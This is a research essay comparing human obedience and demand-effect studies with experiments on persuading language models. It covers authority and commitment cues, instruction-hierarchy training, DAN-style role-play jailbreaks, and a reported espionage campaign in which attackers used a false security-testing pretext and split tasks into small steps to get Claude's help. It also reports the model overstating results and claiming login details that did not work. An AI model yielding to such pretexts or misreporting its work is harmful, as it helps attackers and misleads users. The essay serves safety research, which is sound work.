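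In 1975 Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi used Orne's method of describing a study to outsiders. They gave 185 college students in the Boston area questionnaires about the Stanford prison procedure. About four in five worked out what the Stanford researchers were trying to show, and roughly 90% predicted that the guards would be hostile and oppressive. Banuazizi and Movahedi concluded that the Stanford guards had acted out a stereotype that the study encouraged. The Stanford researchers had also given all the volunteers a direct hint by telling them, before anyone knew who would be a guard, that prisoners should expect harassment.

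The survey shows that the guards could have guessed what the researchers expected, but it doesn't show that they acted on the guess. Only 47% of the students thought they would be aggressive guards themselves, so students could know the stereotype without expecting to follow it. Some students expected prisoners to rebel, others expected them to be passive, and others thought it would depend on the guards. This disagreement makes a shared stereotype a poor explanation for the prisoners' breakdowns, and Banuazizi and Movahedi did not use it to explain them.

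Critics answered that new guards in real prisons also start out with little more than a stereotype, so acting on one may be part of how real prisons work. Banuazizi and Movahedi replied that a real prison also has its own informal hierarchies, rewards and punishments, and that researchers must show a mock prison works the same way before drawing conclusions from it. They are right that, without this evidence, the Stanford study can't prove how real prisons work.

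### How large are demand effects?

Orne showed that demand characteristics could matter, but he could not say how much they usually do. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a method for estimating this. They deliberately create demand by asking some participants to do more of something than they normally would and others to do less, then use the two groups' averages as bounds. If the cues in an ordinary experiment are no stronger than these open requests, the average without any demand lies between the bounds.

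In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. The online appendix to *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* reports that players gave an average of 25.2% when the researchers asked for less and 43.3% when they asked for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a second version of the game describes the stranger as poor, and that players give 50% and 62% under the same two requests. The description would then raise giving by at least 50 − 43.3 = 6.7 percentage points, even if demand had pushed giving down as far as possible in the first version and up as far as possible in the second. The largest possible effect is 62 − 25.2 = 36.8 points. If players asked for less had given 40% in the second version, demand could account for the whole difference.

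An open request for a favour is far stronger than the hints in most experiments. De Quidt and colleagues, whose online experiments had about 19,000 participants, also tested a weaker form in which they only said what they expected participants to do. Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds then averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they take as a sign that typical demand effects are modest. Their appendix classes 180 of 266 participants as going along with the researchers' request and only 7 as defying it, so contrary participants seem to be rare, at least in games for small sums.

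Some large studies have found no effect. Mummolo and Peterson, two political scientists, told some participants in survey experiments that the researchers expected one result and told others that they expected the opposite. Across five surveys with more than 12,000 respondents, they found no evidence that this changed people's answers. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, revealed the hypothesis to some of their 2,254 participants. This changed what people believed the study was about, but not how they shared money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a group.

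The psychologist Nicholas Coles is less reassured, because many other preregistered experiments have found demand effects (Coles, 2025). He and his colleagues pooled 252 results from 52 studies in *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*. On average, telling participants what the researchers expected moved their responses 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

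The effect varies widely around the average of 0.21. In a new study, it could plausibly fall between −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, and 0.89, a large shift towards it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are negative. Demand can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one, and researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting 0.21. Economists still tend to be optimistic. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

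Effects of this size could not produce Milgram's results by themselves. Only 2.5% of his participants went to 450 volts when they could choose the voltage, compared with 65% under orders. If people's willingness to continue follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.21 standard deviations would raise 2.5% to about 4%, and even a shift of 0.89 would raise it to only about 14%. The comparison is rough, because a sentence on a screen influences people much less than an hour in a laboratory with an experimenter. Explicit hints may also provoke the scrupulous honesty that Orne described, so they are a poor test of the subtle cues he thought most powerful.

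The modern studies also measure only part of what Orne had in mind, namely whether people change their behaviour to support a hypothesis. Orne and Holland's main claim about Milgram was that participants trusted the experimenter to keep everyone safe, and a person can have that trust without knowing or caring what the hypothesis is. Small demand effects in a money-sharing game therefore provide almost no evidence about Orne and Holland's claim.

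### What the person believes about the harm

Orne and Holland conclude that participants who think the situation is safe and those who take it at face value are, in effect, in different experiments, even if they press the same switches. The obedience of someone who thinks the shocks are fake may predict how he would act in another experiment, but not whether he would hurt a stranger outside one.

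Participants can think that the experimenter wants them to do something without thinking that it is harmless. Someone told to give electric shocks may obey because he believes that the shocks are fake and that obedience is the right response. The Stanford guards may also have been trying to help the study by doing what they thought the researchers wanted, but none of them doubted that the prisoners' distress was real. Compliance shows that a role or an authority has overcome an objection to harming people only when the person complying believes that the act will do harm.

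Holland's three groups showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal these beliefs, so an experiment has to change them one at a time. Giving participants proof that the danger is real tests whether they complied because they didn't believe in it. If they comply less after learning that the researcher would be just as happy with a refusal, they were trying to please the researcher. The same ambiguity affects tests of language models, which sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

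People who mistakenly believe an act is safe can still cause harm. Orne and Holland accept that an unscrupulous experimenter could exploit participants' trust, just as a doctor could poison a patient who takes pills without question. They consider this trust reasonable because laboratories, like hospitals, have safeguards. Someone posing as a scientist can exploit that trust without providing the safeguards, and so can a user who tells a model that a harmful request is part of an approved safety test.

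## Prompt experiments on authority and persuasion

To measure how a claim of authority affects a model, researchers write two prompts that match in length, tone and setting but differ in one social cue, such as who is asking. They send both prompts to the model hundreds of times and compare how often it complies. If the prompts match in everything else, the difference in compliance is the effect of the cue.

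### Seven kinds of persuasion

The best-known experiments of this kind test seven principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, one of the researchers, had earlier described in people. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The model complied 33.3% of the time with the control prompts and 72.0% of the time with the persuasive ones. For example, it delivered the insult 72% of the time when the user said that a world-famous AI developer had promised it would help, and 32% of the time when the user attributed the promise to a man who knew nothing about AI.

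In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the test more rigorously on GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of the three models, six substances, seven persuasion principles and two prompt versions, for a total of 126,000. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

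| Principle | What the cue changes | Control | With cue | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered a milder question | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | The user praises the model | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user claims to have taken more trouble | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | Time seems to be short | 54% | 63% | 9 |
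| Social proof | Other people commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | A sister asks, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Commitment accounts for about a third of the overall effect. Without it, the average rise is about 12 points instead of 16.

These rates include partial answers, which name ingredients but leave out details such as quantities. A grading model scored the replies, and its scores correlated at about 0.73 with those of human raters. That is good enough to detect large differences between prompts, but any single rate may be inaccurate.

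The size of the effect also depends on which requests the researchers chose. After a pilot, they picked substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. For these substances, persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If the same multiplier applied to a request that models answer 1% of the time, persuasion would raise that rate to only about 1.9%. The 16-point rise is therefore a poor guide to how much persuasion affects the requests that models refuse most firmly.

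The large number of conversations can also give a false impression of precision. Five hundred replies to one prompt are more like 500 sessions with one participant who forgets each session than like 500 participants. They show the effect of that prompt on that model very accurately, but each principle had only one pair of prompts. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the effects varied greatly with the wording. The effects also varied between models and substances. Wharton's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that for one substance the sister's request raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, a rise almost three times the average effect of unity.

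The newer models also detected crude appeals. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance plummets when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make some appeals subtler. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle in the study. Because the researchers had adapted the appeals to these models, this result shows that someone can find a version of each appeal that works, but not that a typical version would.

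### What the authority comparison isolates

Both prompts in the 2026 authority test cast the model as a chemistry student with a famous chemist and a stranger nearby. The prompts differ only in whether the chemist or the stranger asks the question, so the role and the fictional scene cannot explain the 10-point rise.

The chemist has expertise and fame, and she presumably knows more about the answer than the student does, but she has no power over the student in the scene and gives no orders. Milgram's experimenter, by contrast, ran the session and told participants to continue. Psychologists have long distinguished expert power, which comes from what a person knows, from legitimate power, which comes from a recognised right to direct others. The authority prompt tests a form of expert power, so even a large effect would provide little evidence about obedience.

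The effect may come from the request's apparent legitimacy rather than deference to expertise. A chemist has a professional reason to ask about chemistry, so her request looks more legitimate than a stranger's. The authority prompt in the 2025 study has a similar problem. A famous AI developer is likely to know what a model is allowed to do, so his assurance is evidence that the request is acceptable, and a model could respond to that evidence rather than to his rank.

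The unity test suggests another explanation. A sister has no special expertise or professional reason to ask, but she raised compliance by twice as much as the chemist did. Both tests use the same control, in which an unknown woman walks up to a student and asks how to make a regulated substance. This may look suspicious, and replacing her with almost anyone the student knows or recognises might remove the suspicion.

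A result from the commitment test supports this reading. Its control was the bare question, with no role, scene or earlier exchange, and the models answered it 47% of the time. They answered the stranger 25% of the time and the famous chemist 35% of the time. The scene with the stranger therefore seems to have lowered compliance by 22 points, and replacing the stranger with the chemist raised it by only 10, so this authority prompt did not work as a jailbreak when compared with the plain request. The researchers did not design the bare question as a baseline for the scenes, which differ from it in many ways, but the models and substances were the same.

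An experiment could vary rank and purpose independently. The same chemistry question could come from an unknown student preparing for an exam, who has a purpose but no rank, or from a famous general with no evident reason to ask. If claiming to be the general raised compliance and claiming to be the student did not, that would be evidence of deference.

### Commitment and the foot in the door

The commitment test borrows the foot-in-the-door technique, which Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They telephoned women in California and asked them a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they made a much larger request, to let five or six men spend two hours in the house listing every product in it. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call.

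In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving in their front gardens. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign on the same subject two weeks earlier. A small favour on a different subject also raised agreement, to a little under half, even though a different person made the second request.

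Later research found much smaller effects. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Meta-analyses from that decade found an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between the small favour and later agreement. If about half of all people agree, that is a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points in agreement.

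| | Without the smaller request | After it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household visit, 1966 | 22% | 53% | 3.9 |
| Garden sign, 1966 | 17% | 76% | about 16 |
| Typical human effect, if half agree overall | 40–45% | 55–60% | 1.5–2.3 |
| Three reasoning models, 2026 | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |

Commitment thus affected the models about as much as it affected people in the classic experiments, and considerably more than it affects people on average. The effect was even stronger in GPT-4o mini, which always delivered the harsher insult after agreeing to a mild one, compared with 19% of the time without the first exchange.

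In 1999 Tanya Chartrand, Sherri Pinckert and Jerry Burger found that making a small request first backfired when the same person made the larger request immediately afterwards. People then agreed less often than those who had received only the larger request, presumably because they felt they had already done their share. In the model experiments, the same user also made the larger request immediately, but compliance rose sharply. Models and people therefore seem to respond in opposite ways under these conditions, although a single experiment on people is thin evidence.

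The process may therefore differ too. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. Something similar could happen in a model, which processes its earlier answer when it writes the next one and may continue as the kind of assistant that answers such questions. But the earlier exchange also makes the conversation look like an ordinary chemistry lesson and shows the kind of answer the user wants, neither of which requires any commitment.

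Freedman and Fraser's first experiment included two control groups that addressed a version of this problem. One group of women heard about the soap survey but answered no questions, and another agreed to answer but never had to. Later, 28% of the first group and 33% of the second agreed to the larger request, so contact alone explained little of the rise to 53%. Meincke and colleagues had no such groups. They could add one by having the model read the milder question and its answer in a conversation between another assistant and another user. If compliance rose just as much, the model's consistency with its own behaviour would be a very unlikely cause.

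People's need for consistency is less well established than it once seemed. Some of the most famous evidence for it comes from essay-writing experiments like the one Spencer and colleagues used as their example. In 2024, *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* questioned whether such experiments provide robust evidence of that need. This does not refute the foot-in-the-door effect, which may have other causes, but it makes "models are consistent, as people are" a weak explanation.

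The reverse technique, which starts with the larger request, would be a better test. Cialdini and colleagues showed in 1975 that people are more willing to do a moderate favour if they have just refused an extreme one. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021. People seem to treat the smaller request as a concession that deserves one in return. An earlier refusal should make a model more likely to refuse again if it merely continues the pattern of its conversation, but more willing to comply if it responds as people do.

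### Expertise and the right to command

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a thesis by Barkett (2026), comes closest to comparing expertise with command. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, rated the same film review, saw each other's ratings and could then change their own. Barkett counted how often each copy moved its rating towards its partner's. In a pilot that gave the copies different credentials, the supposed novice moved only 6 percentage points more often than the supposed expert, which was not statistically significant. Barkett then called one copy the team leader and the other a junior trainee, and stated whose judgment took precedence. The junior moved in 59% of trials and the leader in 24%, a gap of 35 points.

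When the copies had equal status, each moved a little over 40% of the time. The hierarchy therefore made the leader move less often and the junior move more often. Barkett's explanation is that a credential is only information about the model's partner, whereas a statement about precedence is an instruction on how to weigh the two ratings. This is plausible, since developers train models to follow instructions. But the second version added job titles and the statement about precedence together, so either could have caused the larger gap.

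Barkett also paired GPT-4.1 nano with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and concluded that differences in ability outweigh status. GPT-3.5 Turbo moved in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its status, so the status labels seem not to have affected it. GPT-4.1 nano moved in 37% of trials as the leader and in about 76% as an equal or a junior. A simpler explanation for these results is that the two models responded differently to the labels, which doesn't require either one to detect the other's ability.

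Film ratings involve no harm, but *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful orders. It gave 20 models multiple-choice medical decisions under pressures modelled on Milgram's experiment. Across about 10 million answers, authority had a reliable but tiny effect. The models chose an unsafe option 14.3% of the time without added pressure, 16.0% after an explicit order from a superior, and 15.3% after an assurance that someone else was responsible.

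If models had anything like Milgram's agentic state, the assurance about responsibility should have mattered more than that. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the version without added pressure could also contain an unsafe request. In the cases based on real hospital records, for instance, the prompt asked the model to skip a follow-up that a doctor had recommended. Some models may already have been following that instruction, in which case the superior's order would have had little further effect.

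A one-sentence reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe had a much larger effect, lowering the rate of unsafe choices under a superior's order from 16.0% to 9.6%. Omar and colleagues' figures suggest that mentioning safety in a prompt matters more than having a superior give the order, although they describe the models as consistently obedient.

This seems to conflict with *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, in which a manager's authorization sharply reduced rule-following. The results may differ because a manager can often grant an exception to a company rule, while a senior doctor cannot make an unsafe discharge safe by ordering it. An agent that accepts the manager's exception may therefore conclude that the action is allowed.

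### Status between AI agents

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* examines how status affects compliance when both speakers are models. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi gave pairs of agents unequal jobs, such as school principal and teacher, and had one ask the other for something it should refuse. Some of these requests were as mild as a dirty joke. Across six models, agents complied 2 to 4 percentage points more often when the requester had the higher status. GPT-5, for example, complied 7.4% of the time with a high-status requester and 5.2% with a low-status one.

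Swapping the principal and the teacher changes who answers as well as who asks, so the difference could come from models playing teachers more permissively than principals, whoever is asking. Having a teacher answer both a principal and another teacher would avoid this problem.

Status had less effect on larger models. With a high-status requester, compliance rose from 3.2% to 6.5% in a 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral but went from 2.4% to 2.2% in a 24-billion-parameter version. An instruction not to defer to status brought GPT-5's compliance down to 0.3% or less for both kinds of requester, although it barely helped the smaller models. The effect is unlikely to be a deep feature of how GPT-5 works, since one sentence can nearly remove it.

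In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave the label of authority to someone giving an answer, not someone making a request. Four small open models answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. When three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct answer 15.6% of the time. Giving one peer a title such as team leader raised this to 20.6%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the figure was 62.9% without a title, and a title added only about 2 percentage points.

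The number of agreeing peers thus mattered far more than rank. Qu and colleagues also report that models followed titled peers about 28 to 30 points more often when five peers had titles than when one did, whether those peers were right or wrong. The titles may explain little of this rise. The untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so going from one title to five also turned the titled side from a minority of one into a majority of five.

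Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the damage done by six wrong peers from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the models less likely to accept a correction when their peers were right.

### The authority that models are trained to recognise

When a prompt invokes a famous chemist or a team leader, that person's authority comes only from the meaning of the words. Developers train models to recognise a different kind of authority, which depends on where an instruction comes from. The trained ranking of these sources is called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which ranks the company that makes the model highest, followed by the business that builds a product on the model, the user, and finally text that tools return, such as web pages.

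The rule applies instructions in order of rank, starting with the highest. Each instruction narrows the set of replies the model can give. If none of the remaining replies would satisfy an instruction, the model ignores that instruction. For example, if a business requires answers in English, a user who asks for a short answer should get a short one in English, and a user who asks for French should still get English.

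The software around the model marks the source of each message, and the hierarchy ranks messages by that source. A claim inside a message should not change its rank, so a user who claims to be a safety auditor is still a user. An authority cue works only if the model lets the content of a message override its source.

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 mini to follow the hierarchy by reinforcement learning:

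1. They write a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a number secret, and a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it.
2. An attacking model with no safety training writes a lower-ranking message meant to make GPT-5 mini break the instruction. It tries the message out, sees whether it worked and revises it.
3. GPT-5 mini answers the final message several times, and training makes the replies that pass the check more likely.
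4. Some tasks contain requests that only look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. This keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

The checking program has an advantage over a grading model because, according to *IF-RewardBench* (2026), grading models often give higher grades to replies that follow the user and violate the higher-ranking system prompt. Training on such grades could teach a model to put the user's instructions above the system prompt.

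After training, GPT-5 mini followed the higher-ranking instruction in an average of 94.1% of cases across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against human attackers who adapted to its replies, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also got better at resisting fake system messages, the closest equivalent in these tests to impersonating an authority. But it became slightly less pleasant to use, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations fell from 71% to 66%.

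Other models vary widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations, which followed the hierarchy between 32.9% and 97.8% of the time. On average, they put system instructions above the user's in 84.6% of conflicts, but put the user's instructions above text from a tool in only 69.6%. McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, so they have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, though a range this wide is hard to attribute to bias.

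Not long ago, models were much worse at following the system prompt when it conflicted with the user. In *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025), six models followed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of simple conflicts over matters such as length or capital letters. The tests are too different to measure the improvement precisely, and progress has been uneven. Of the eight models in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user and others were unaffected by which one an instruction came from.

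Even the best models struggle when conflicting instructions have many ranks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models conflicting instructions with up to 12 numbered levels of privilege, and leading models completed only about 40% of the tasks correctly. This score understates how often models handle individual instructions correctly, because a single mistake fails the task. A model that handles each of six independent instructions correctly 86% of the time will get all six right in only about 40% of tasks. But changing only the format of the ranks lowered some leading models' scores by more than 8 points, so their ability to follow ranks depends partly on how the ranks are written.

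When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed, nearly every participant immediately stopped giving shocks. The instruction hierarchy, by contrast, specifies which source a model should follow and has no general rule that the model should stop when sources conflict. A model that obeys it perfectly will therefore continue if the higher-ranking source tells it to.

### How human is "parahuman"?

Meincke and colleagues call models "parahuman" because they respond to persuasion as if they had human motives, despite lacking human experience. This is partly right about outcomes, since all seven principles raised compliance, as they are supposed to do in people. But the study had no human participants, so it provides no direct human comparison for the sizes of the effects. Commitment affected the models more than it usually affects people. Adding authority to a friendly question raised compliance by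 10 points, while Milgram's orders raised people's willingness to give dangerous shocks by roughly 60.

There is much less evidence that models and people are sensitive to the same things. Both resist persuasion when they notice it, which supports the claim. However, post-training could produce this resistance in a model by teaching it that manipulation is a sign of a harmful request, without anything like a person's irritation at being manipulated. Immediate repetition by the same requester seems to weaken commitment in people but not in models. Credentials alone barely affected Barkett's models, whereas people in a 1972 experiment that Barkett cites deferred to higher military rank even on visual judgments unrelated to rank.

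Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something if the prompt cites a survey of people who recommended it, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. People tend to follow others like themselves. If a model did the same and saw itself as an AI, the survey of AIs should have worked better. The result makes more sense if the model is imitating a person or treats people as a better source of advice.

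Meincke and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but suggest that models absorb patterns of deference from human writing and that training on human ratings then rewards socially agreeable replies. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini similarly says that the agents copy the dynamics of real conversations. Vijjini and co-authors compared model versions from two stages of post-training, found little difference in the effects of status, and concluded that these effects arise mainly from pre-training and the conversation itself. But both versions had already been through some post-training, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect of the earlier stage.

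Meincke and colleagues also argue that the susceptibility must lie below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked on models that reason. However, all three of their models had reasoning switched on. The effect was weaker than in 2025, which could be due to the reasoning, the newer training or the harder requests. Testing the same models with reasoning switched off would show how much reasoning reduces the effect.

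The authority and unity prompts also cast the model as a student. A student might well answer a famous chemist or a sister, so the model may be predicting what its character would do without deferring to anyone itself. Researchers could measure how much of the effect depends on the role by asking the same questions on behalf of the same people, but leaving the model in its usual assistant persona.

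## Role-play jailbreaks in real use and under test

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and its users soon began trading prompts that got around its refusals by giving it a role. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets up to December 2023. Users of these platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks. The best-known jailbreak told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character with none of ChatGPT's rules.

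### The jailbreaks of 2022 and 2023

Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine members. In the oldest large family, users told ChatGPT to play DAN and insisted that DAN could ignore the rules. In another, they asked for two characters, one who answered normally and one who always took the opposite view. In others, they set the request in a fictional world or asked for a character who swore in every sentence.

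Some prompts also contained something like an authority cue. One family included the claim that ChatGPT was running in a special developer mode, and another included the claim that the conversation was exempt from the usual ethical rules. Success rates for these prompts measure the combined effect of roles and claims of permission.

Most prompt families disappeared quickly. On average, the small ones lasted 42 days and the 11 large ones lasted 208 days. The original DAN family lasted nine months, from January to October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and adapted the prompts that worked and dropped the rest. If so, the prompts that lasted show what a role can do after months of public trial and error, which is probably much more than a typical role does.

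The researchers then asked six models 390 questions, with and without jailbreaks from the large families. The questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak and 68.5% with one, but the effect varied greatly between subjects.

| Subject | Plain question | With a jailbreak | Change (points) |
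|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | +62.5 |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | +55.3 |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | +46.4 |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | −0.1 |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | −5.4 |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | −7.1 |

The jailbreaks had large effects on subjects that GPT-3.5 normally refused to help with. On subjects it normally answered, they either made no difference or led to refusals. For example, when a user asked for campaign emails, one character declined, saying its only purpose was to satisfy men's desires. Dolly, an open model that already rarely refused, answered 85.7% of plain questions and 87.0% of those with a jailbreak. An average over all 13 subjects therefore depends heavily on how many of them the model refuses without a jailbreak.

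In November 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 that answered 41.6% of the plain questions but only 10.3% when they came with the same jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks now made an answer less likely. The model also refused harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, when they came with prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard against the prompts themselves. Rewording the prompts brought the average success rate back up to between 27% and 39%, which suggests that the safeguard detected familiar wording more than role-play itself.

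### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented use of role-play in a real attack relied on a much more ordinary story than DAN. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude, the company's AI model, to attack roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

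Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the attackers got around this training, and Anthropic wrote that "the key was role-play". The attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also gave Claude personas and divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

The attackers' role mattered most in this case. A DAN prompt asks the model to become someone who doesn't care about the rules, whereas the attackers gave Claude a reason to think that their requests broke no rules. Security testers do many of the same things as intruders and differ mainly in having the system owner's permission. Claude was therefore closer to the participants Orne and Holland described, who obeyed because they trusted the experimenter to keep everyone safe. The case shows that a false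 pretext can work on a model, but it is poor evidence that playing a role overcame an objection to causing harm.

It is also unclear how much the pretext contributed. Nobody ran the same campaign without the pretext, or with the pretext but without dividing up the work. If the individual tasks looked harmless, Claude might have carried out many of them for a user who gave no explanation.

The attackers' sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it identified. Claude had complied with the attackers, but it was less useful to them because it often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

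Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this method, in which AI agents carry out most of an attack under light human direction, has since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in the cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. However, the company can report only the misuse it detects, and attackers may have preferred models with weaker safeguards.

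### How role-play fares against newer models

Old-style role-play now rarely works on the strongest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence with 7,826 harmful requests. One set of attacks applied six fixed templates to every request, including DAN-style role-play, encoding the text, and presenting it as an encyclopedia article. A second attack used another model to rewrite each request once, with persuasive devices such as authority, role-play and hypothetical scenarios. In a third, the attacking model kept revising its prompts in response to the target's replies.

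| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates, including role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewrites guided by the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The templates succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8. Even if all 80 successes had come from the role-play template, it would have worked on only about 1% of the requests.

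The persuasive rewrites did better, especially against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. According to Franco, Fable 5.1 was vulnerable to plausible professional purposes, such as those of a researcher studying coercion or a novelist writing a violent scene. These stories resemble the espionage group's pretext more than DAN because they make the request look legitimate. The rewrites mixed several kinds of persuasion, so the 7.63% is not a success rate for role-play alone. Franco also used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which could explain part of its higher rate.

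Fable 5 is probably less resistant to the repeated rewrites than it looks. It returned an empty reply to 43.9% of the prompts in the second and third attacks combined, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, the repeated rewrites succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8, while the single rewrite still succeeded much less often on Fable 5, 0.7% against 3.1%. Franco treats the empty replies as refusals by the model, but a filter around the model could also produce them.

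Developers have strengthened both the models and the filters. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. In a separate overview of the model's safety, OpenAI says the improvement extends to longer tasks. These figures are for jailbreaks in general, so role-play may be more or less effective than the average.

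Classifiers, the filters around a model, provide a second defence. Anthropic explains in the system card for Fable 5 (a developer's published account of a model's abilities and risks) that when the model's cybersecurity classifiers detect a request in their area, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak but accepts that its classifiers will still block some harmless uses.

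When a model has several layers of defence, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Developers also measure resistance differently. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave success rates for attacks with up to 200 attempts, so its figures are not comparable with OpenAI's.

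Progress has also been uneven across companies. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* tested somewhat older models that accept images as well as text. GPT-5.2 gave safe replies to 97% of adversarial prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL fell to about 60% on one set of tests. Role-play that disguised the harmful purpose was a frequent cause of failure.

### The same request with a different role

Tests of finished products show whether role-play works, but they do not isolate what the role contributes. In an early and influential attempt to isolate it, *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues chose one question for each of 43 kinds of harmful content and had GPT-4 write personas willing to give a harmful answer. With these personas, the share of harmful replies rose from 0.23% to 42.48% in GPT-4, from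 1.40% to 61.03% in Claude 2 and from 0.23% to 35.92% in Vicuna, an open model.

For GPT-4, the rise of 42 percentage points is a much more reliable measure of the effect than the 185-fold increase Shah and colleagues describe. They collected only 20 plain replies to each question, 860 in all, and the 0.23% that were harmful amount to two replies. A third harmful reply would have cut the ratio to about 122.

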